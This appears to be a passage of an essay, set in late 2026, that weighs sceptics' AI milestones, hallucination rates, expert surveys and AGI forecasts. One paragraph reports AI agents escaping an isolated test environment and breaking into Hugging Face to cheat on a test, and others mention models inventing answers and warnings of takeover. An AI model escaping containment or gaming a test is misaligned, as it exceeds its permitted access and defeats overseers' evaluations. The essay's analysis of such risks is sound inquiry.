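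Mitchell's argument about the second fallacy has held up better. She listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that are easy for people but hardest for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement is still hard for them, though conversation is no longer among the hardest tasks.

### Mathematics

In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), Aaronson described his first paper in which a key step of the main proof came from an AI. He and Freek Witteveen were studying a matrix that changes with a parameter θ. They needed to show that its largest eigenvalue (a number that measures how much the matrix can stretch things) couldn't start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1. GPT-5 first gave them a confident but wrong answer. After half an hour of correction, it suggested summing 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes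 2 to this sum and an eigenvalue of 0.999 contributes 1,000, so the sum becomes very large whenever any eigenvalue gets near 1. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in θ whose degree the researchers could control, which let them limit how the sum behaves.

Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have found this themselves within a week or two, and a reader soon proposed a simpler function. Aaronson also thought the AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but could help people who were stuck.

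That judgement was out of date within a year. Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. His favourite concerned the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but seems to be far harder to compute. The model proved that the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix must grow at least as fast as n² log log n.

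Two of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the proof applied decades-old techniques, and that mathematicians already had stronger bounds for other polynomials. Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck at n² for so long. The exchange matters for judging AI because a sceptic can describe almost any proof as a new use of old methods, but could say the same of most good papers by people. Aaronson concluded that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in his field in the style he had known.

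Benchmark scores rose just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

In November an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed in 2008. It says that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model inside its research system and had a complete proof on the third day.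 Four researchers at Stanford had proved only a special case that August. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct.

Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. It is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* connected the announcement with a new round of warnings.

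On his blog, Aaronson described how quickly such news had become ordinary. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) he discussed a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Its authors credited the main ideas entirely to an AI. In a post of 25 November he mentioned another AI-assisted paper that would have been one of the top results of 2025, and admitted that he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

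Mitchell could fairly reply that she listed complex mathematical problems among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines. But she also wrote that nobody knew how to give machines the ability to abstract and draw analogies, and it is hard to see how anyone could do research mathematics without some version of both.

### Reliable answers and lasting memory

The same kind of system that proves theorems still makes things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions that it can't answer correctly. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

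These rates are shares of the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. At a rate of 59%, it will give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. At 4%, it will give only one or two wrong answers. The spread between companies suggests that language models can avoid guessing, but two of the leading developers have plainly not solved the problem.

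Unreliable systems can still prove theorems if something else checks their proofs. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, checked the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. With such a checker, it makes little difference how many wrong proofs a model produces before it finds a right one. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean's language matches the conjecture, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Marcus was right that deep learning alone would not be reliable, and the solution partly resembles his own remedy, since Lean uses the kind of explicit symbols and rules he recommended.

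Programmers have a similar advantage, because they can run the code that an AI writes and see whether it works. Brooks once asked ChatGPT how to carry out a delicate operation on a new Apple chip, and its detailed instructions used plausibly named functions that did not exist. By January 2026 he thought that coding assistants had made real progress. Reliability remains a serious problem in work such as legal writing, where no automatic check alerts a lawyer to an invented precedent.

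Language models also lack lasting memory. Training fixes a model's weights, and later conversations with users do not change them. The model can use the text in front of it but retains nothing from it once it is gone. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The Week reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared working with current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

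Brooks predicted that a conversational agent with long-term memory would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in products in 2025. He now considers this too optimistic. He thinks such an agent will need a record of past episodes and probably continuous changes to the model itself, and that existing work on these is not yet advanced enough.

Developers have partly worked around this by having an AI agent write notes, which it reads when it starts again. Physical Superintelligence builds its own memory systems for scientific research, according to UA.News, and whatever its system used was good enough for three days' work on one conjecture. But notes may be a poor substitute for practice, just as reading a perfect diary of someone else's piano lessons would not teach you to play.

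The first of Etzioni's canaries is closely related, and the evidence on it is mixed. An AI agent with a general aim can choose data, write the training program, study the errors and try again, which is most of what the learner driver did. Such agents already do much of the work at AI companies. *Is This the Singularity?* cites a figure from Anthropic that its models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May 2026. But people usually supply the aim. After the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, people at the company set its system to work on related problems. And when an agent trains a model, it is generally improving a different model rather than itself.

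### Cars, hands and paid work

Etzioni would count the driving canary as dead only when cars could drive as well as people. By one measure, they now drive better. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (*Fortune*, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

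Driverless cars are still worse than people at coping with the unexpected. When traffic lights failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals. But many of them first asked a person for confirmation, and there were too few people to answer, so stationary taxis blocked already busy junctions. On 19 May 2026 the company stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. It later returned, but on 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

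In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. On a plain reading, that prediction failed years ago, but Brooks reads it differently in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have happened early but is not what its promoters promised. He points out that Waymo relies on customer agents, on remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open.

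This is partly right, because a car that sometimes needs remote advice is not fully autonomous. But shutting a door isn't driving, and in 2018 most people would have called a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless.

Brooks's record on robots is much stronger. In January 2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a household robot that could navigate a cluttered home and handle even a single step. He had seen no robot do anything remotely like what a nine-year-old can do, which is to carry a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase to a dark porch and work out how to open the drop box. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He blames the training methods, which treat a robot like a video game character and ignore the forces and inertia that a real body has to manage. By the summer he was ready to confirm two of his robot predictions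 eighteen months early, because robots had made no visible progress in delivering parcels to the door or physically caring for the elderly.

The AI doctor has been partly achieved. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google compared a medical chatbot with family doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. Specialist doctors rated the chatbot higher on most measures. The test covered the interview and the diagnosis, which Etzioni thought would require an understanding of people, language and medicine. It did not cover the physical examination or the rest of a doctor's work.

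None of the sceptics' lists included ordinary office work as such, although it is closer than most of their tests to what people mean by human-level AI. For the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

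The remaining 59% would still leave many clients unsatisfied. Freelance projects also suit a worker who retains nothing from earlier work, since each project comes with its own instructions and files and ends on delivery. Permanent jobs don't work this way. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

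### Has the singularity begun?

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced in the summer of 2026 that the singularity had arrived, Marcus tested the claim against several definitions. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the machines off, and greed is the main reason they don't. If it means that people merge with computers, he thought they clearly hadn't. Another definition is that nobody can foresee the future any more, and he doubted that this was true. He also thought it laughable to suggest that anyone had built Good's ultraintelligent machine. He added that several companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

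The question of control was more active than this suggests. That summer, AI agents running on OpenAI's technology escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get better scores on a test. Marcus called the incident a drill because a human had launched it and the usual safeguards were off. Aaronson said it was exactly the sort of event that people had been ridiculed for predicting, though he took some comfort that the agents were only trying to cheat. Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark disagreed in a debate about whether to blame a rogue AI or human error. But Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, agreed with Tegmark that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need.

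Bostrom saw "first stirrings" but no continual learning, which put his view between Altman's and Marcus's. He also warned that the moment of arrival might be impossible to notice, just as an astronaut falling into a large black hole feels nothing when crossing the horizon and only later finds that there is no way back.

If Bostrom is right about that, the fact that life still seems normal is only weak evidence that the singularity has not begun, and no evidence that it has. Marcus is correct on Good's definition, since a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would not fail most of a set of freelance projects. But this shows only where AI stood in 2026. It lends little support to his further forecast that superintelligence will probably not come this decade. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November some experts were saying it might come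 as soon as the following year.

### Moved goalposts or the wrong goals?

The table gives the state of each ability in December 2026, and whether AI turned out to need it for the progress described above.

| Ability | Who named it | State in December 2026 | Did AI need it to get this far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and everyday common sense | Etzioni, Mitchell | Met, through training on text | Yes, but not an infant's way of learning it |
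| World model for acting in the world | LeCun | Missing in household robots, disputed in language models | Not in the form LeCun proposed |
| Reliable reasoning | Marcus | Bypassed where a program can check the answer, missing elsewhere | Not where there is a checker |
| Setting its own learning problems | Etzioni | Partly met, but people usually choose the aim | Only in part |
| Driving | Etzioni, Brooks | Met on many city streets, with human help | No |
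| A doctor's whole job | Etzioni | Partly met | No |
| Dexterous hands | Brooks | Missing | No |
| Memory that grows with experience | Brooks, Bostrom | Missing, with notes as a substitute | No, but many jobs may need it |

Enthusiasts complain that such a table shows sceptics repeatedly changing which abilities they demand of machines. In 2020 sceptics argued that AI wasn't imminent because machines couldn't understand the word "it". Machines can now do that and can also prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but sceptics now object that they can't carry a parcel upstairs.

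The complaint about moving goalposts is fair against anyone who treated conversation as the deep problem and then lost interest in it, but less fair against the people who wrote lists. Brooks has never changed the wording of his 2018 predictions, which included hands and lasting memory before language models succeeded. His "hemming and hawing" does move a goalpost, but he has moved another in the opposite direction by agreeing to count taxis with remote human help towards his prediction about fifty American cities. Marcus took his ten tasks from a bet he had made about eighteen months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Enthusiasts move goalposts too. "Self-driving car" once meant a private car that could take its owner anywhere, and Altman's singularity is a good deal milder than Good's.

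The sceptics' better defence is that the tests were never the real prerequisites. In people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can also remember yesterday and make a cup of tea, so an examiner who tests one ability learns something about the others. Machines' abilities don't go together in the same way. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, deny that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder". So a machine that passes a test may have acquired that one ability and little else, as Mitchell's warning about the names of tests also suggests.

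I think this defence is largely right, but it is expensive.

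## Whether anyone can tell how far off it is

If conversation and theorem-proving were never the real prerequisites, sceptics can no longer measure the distance by what machines still can't do. The people who listed those abilities didn't know what the real prerequisites were, and nobody can estimate how long it will take to supply something without knowing what it is. The distance argument depends on such an estimate, because a problem can be hard without its solution being far off. The obvious substitute is to ask AI researchers for a date and check how accurate such predictions have been.

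### Asking the researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Toby Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialty whose researchers are trying to build such machines.

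Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues have since run a larger series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years.

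They asked some respondents about jobs instead of tasks, and specifically when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but the average forecast for jobs did not reach a 50% chance for 122 years. The gap between the job and task forecasts has appeared in every survey since. The table gives the year in which the average forecast reached 50%.

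| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know what causes the gap (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). People asked about occupations had to think first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and this may have made them more cautious. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

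A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023 half the respondents named the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of success within fixed numbers of years. Both methods describe how the same probability rises over time, but the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

Some answers from the 2016 survey are hard to reconcile. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to last for 109 years. For their North American counterparts, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to the forecasts, so the most experienced researchers apparently had no special knowledge of the timing.

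The forecasts respond to events. The date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months around the launch of ChatGPT. The most recent survey in the series dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. It also reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

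Two polls from 2026 show that experts still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a standing panel known as LEAP. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

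Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. About 22% thought it already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The sample is small and the definition is less demanding than LEAP's, but the results still differ enormously from LEAP's.

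In the same poll, 52% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% held both opinions. So a researcher who thinks that current methods are inadequate need not think that AGI is far off. Sceptics often cite a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers, which Voss (2026) mentions again in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but this doesn't show when they expected AGI to arrive.

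### What Etzioni's poll left out

Etzioni used a survey to argue that there was little to worry about. In 2016 he sent one question to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asking when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

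Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, a leading AI researcher, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

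Dafoe and Russell also showed that the two surveys agreed about timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, which is consistent with most of Etzioni's respondents putting superintelligence more than 25 years away. And 75% of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would come eventually.

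A multiple-choice question about dates also discards the most useful information, which is how probable each respondent thinks each answer is. A Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60% chance of a longer wait should have chosen "more than 25 years", and so should a Fellow who put those chances at 1% and 99%. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by the value of his data.

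### Always twenty years away?

People have been predicting AI for long enough to have a track record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single date to test two popular jokes about the field.

One joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. That distance suits forecasters, because it makes their work important now and they can retire before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of those placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 did the same. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

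The other joke is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law after two people whose work had suggested it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the evidence did not support the law.

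Their most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions look no different from anyone else's, came from misreading a column in their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the groups differed. The share of predictions that fell between 10 and 25 years ahead was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers.

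The clustering at around twenty years therefore held in these three groups, but not among the remaining forecasters, who placed only 13% of their predictions in that range. The clustering may be partly due to who makes predictions. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that people who publish dates for AI tend to be those who already thought AI was worth their time.

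Armstrong and Sotala also explained why these forecasts are so difficult. People can predict "grind", work that needs mainly time and money, such as making chips steadily faster, but they are much worse at predicting insight. For example, Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested that nobody was on the verge of a proof, but they said any forecast would need very wide error bars. If AI depends on insight, they added, it is even harder to forecast, because nobody knew which insights it would require, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove.

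### Wrong in both directions

Old forecasts of AI are famous for being too early, but some were too pessimistic. In a talk about the same research, Armstrong cited both the optimists of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to get close to AGI in a few months, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred as Dreyfus did, by underestimating AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought AI was 27 years from solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In December 2024 their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone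 underestimated it*. AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

Experts who foresaw that AI might solve a Millennium problem disagreed about how likely it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2025 one quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared many forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath test would be 32% by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most, but it had reached 94% by September. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months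 would have forecast well.

Something similar happened with the LEAP panel's spring survey. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

These results don't show that AGI will also come sooner than expected. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Brooks has been right about robots. A test score is also much easier to extrapolate than the date of an invention that may depend on an unknown idea. Experts have been badly wrong in both directions, so we can't safely correct their forecasts by assuming they are always too early or always too late.

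### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no clear signal would come before AGI. He began with an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting among people who ignored the smoke usually ignored it too. He attributed this to people being more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort.

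In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky observes that someone who sees smoke under a door has better reason to believe there is a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. The advantage of an alarm is that everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment. AGI has no such alarm, because experts have not agreed on any achievement that would mean it was close.

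He also argued that it is no use waiting until AGI feels close because, as he had told Aaronson in 2008, important inventions can still seem decades away five years before they arrive. Dafoe and Russell give the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

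On the discussion site MetaFilter, one reader of the essay objected that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair reply to anyone who picks only inventions that arrived. But Yudkowsky's point holds even if most inventions that look distant really are. Suppose that a technology always looks decades away when it is, and looks decades away 80% of the time when it is five years off. Someone who first thinks the two cases equally likely, and then learns that the technology looks decades away, should raise the chance that it really is from 50% to only 56%.

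The claim that there would be no agreed signal has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has done all of them, but none convinced experts in general that AGI was near. The Cybernews poll began within weeks of AI solving a Millennium problem, and researchers' answers still ranged from "it exists" to "never".

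Yudkowsky's account of embarrassment has held up less well, because many people have reacted without an alarm. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about self-improving superintelligence, and that several researchers at leading companies publicly agreed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents could hold either view without believing that AGI was close, but worrying about AI in public no longer makes people look odd.

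### Uncertainty in the exponent

In a conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009, Aaronson said he could think of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but his "uncertainty was in the exponent". He did not know whether the wait was closer to ten years, a hundred or a thousand. For all he knew, it was thousands of years, and he repeated this when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

The idea is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the wait is somewhere between 10 and 1,000 years, and that equal ratios are equally likely, so that a wait of 10 to 100 years has the same chance as one of 100 to 1,000. Then the chance of arrival within *t* years is

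P(*t*) = ln(*t*/10) / ln(1,000/10).

The chance that AI arrives within 20 years is then ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%. Within 30 years it is ln 3 / ln 100, or about 24%. The chance reaches 50% at 100 years, and the average wait is 215 years. So someone with these beliefs could truthfully say that AI is probably at least a century away and still have to admit a 15% chance of seeing it within two decades.

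The result depends most on the assumption that AI will certainly not arrive in the next ten years. If the range starts at 1 year instead of 10, the chance of AI within 20 years rises from 15% to 43%. Extending the far end from 1,000 years to 10,000 instead lowers the chance only from 15% to 10%.

The probabilities also change as time passes. Someone who adopted the original range in 2009, and has since learned only that superhuman AI has not arrived, should now put the chance of it arriving in the next twenty years at 19%. Progress in AI since 2009 ought to raise that figure.

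In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson partly defended what he had said about AI in the past. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key to AI, and had not foreseen that simply making neural networks larger would achieve so much. Kurzweil had foreseen more, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe a sound method lay behind them. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. In 2014 it had occurred to him that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying.

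He decided that he had been wrong to demand evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and not from people who predicted there wouldn't be one. He had thought that "it might take thousands of years" expressed pure ignorance, but in practice he had used it to justify expecting little change. He compared this to how most of the world treated COVID in early 2020. His rule is never to use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume "that everything will stay basically the same".

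Several experts replied that they had done no better. Misha Belkin, who studies machine learning theory, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested that such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Russell, doubted Kurzweil's reasoning but admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own. He had not resolved this conflict but was leaning towards Kurzweil.

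Aaronson's rule is sound, but it can't be used to date the singularity. If nobody knows when it will happen, we can't conclude either that it is a long way off or that it is soon.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest forecasts come mainly from people who build AI or study its dangers. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Earlier that year he had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

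Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He was warning of a risk rather than giving a most likely date, but his warning makes sense only if very powerful AI could arrive in that time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, expected AI to be able to replace an AI company's programmers in 2028, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). According to the title of the group's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

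Lee mainly discusses a forecast by Nathan Benaich, an investor whose annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee asks how anyone could score it a year later. Benaich does grade his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

In early 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many volunteers' predictions, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020, the site's median forecast had put AGI about fifty years away. The former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade off.

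Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expects a longer wait and says what would count against this view. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly agree that language models had reached a plateau, useful humanoid robots would exist only as demonstrations, and AI would still produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The prediction about robots looks right. The one about breakthroughs failed more than a year before the deadline, and it was central to the argument, because Lunt thought the design of language models prevented the deep thinking that new ideas require.

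Lunt's criticism of *AI 2027* is stronger. *AI 2027* estimates how long it would take to get from AI that outperforms every programmer to AI that outperforms every AI researcher. It lists four possibilities, gives each a probability between 15% and 30%, and assigns them delays of zero, two, five and five years before allowing for help from AI. Lunt asks why the delay should be five years rather than one month or a thousand years, and finds only intuition behind the number, though Lunt admits to relying on intuition too.

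Many of these forecasters have a stake in the answer. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, and Benaich invests in the industry. People who work on AI risk have more reason to do so if the danger is near. Sceptics have reputations to protect, and academics who work on other methods have something to gain if language models fail. These interests are a good reason to check forecasts against the record, but not to assume the opposite is true. On Todd's scoring, the company heads, who had the most money at stake, came closer than the superforecasters, who had the least. Company heads also see new models before anyone else. But being an insider doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Elon Musk has predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026.

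LEAP's experts are among the most cautious of these groups, and they answered before AI solved a Millennium problem. Even their figures imply about a 20% chance that AI will outperform most professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work by 2039. A sceptic can still believe that AGI is probably decades away, but would need to know something these experts don't to be certain of it.

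## Whether distance would justify ignoring it

Even if the cautious forecasters are right and superintelligence is at least fifty years away, the distance argument still depends on its last premise, that distant problems do not warrant concern now. Few people believe this in general. Most think it sensible for a 25-year-old to pay into a pension, though retirement is forty years away. So a sceptic has to explain why superintelligence is different.

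### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known explanation comes from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain and later led research at the Chinese search company Baidu. People usually quote it as a joke, that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng conceded more in the full version, which he gave in a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that in hundreds of years Mars might be so crowded and polluted that people were dying there, which would make it a pressing issue, but that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said that AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he didn't know how to work on that productively either.

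So Ng claimed that nobody could yet do anything useful about this harm, not that distant harms don't matter. A reader made the same point in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). On this reading, Ng objected because he saw no fruitful open problem, and anyone could answer him by finding one.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem arrives and how long a solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody would know how long it would take to learn to deflect it.

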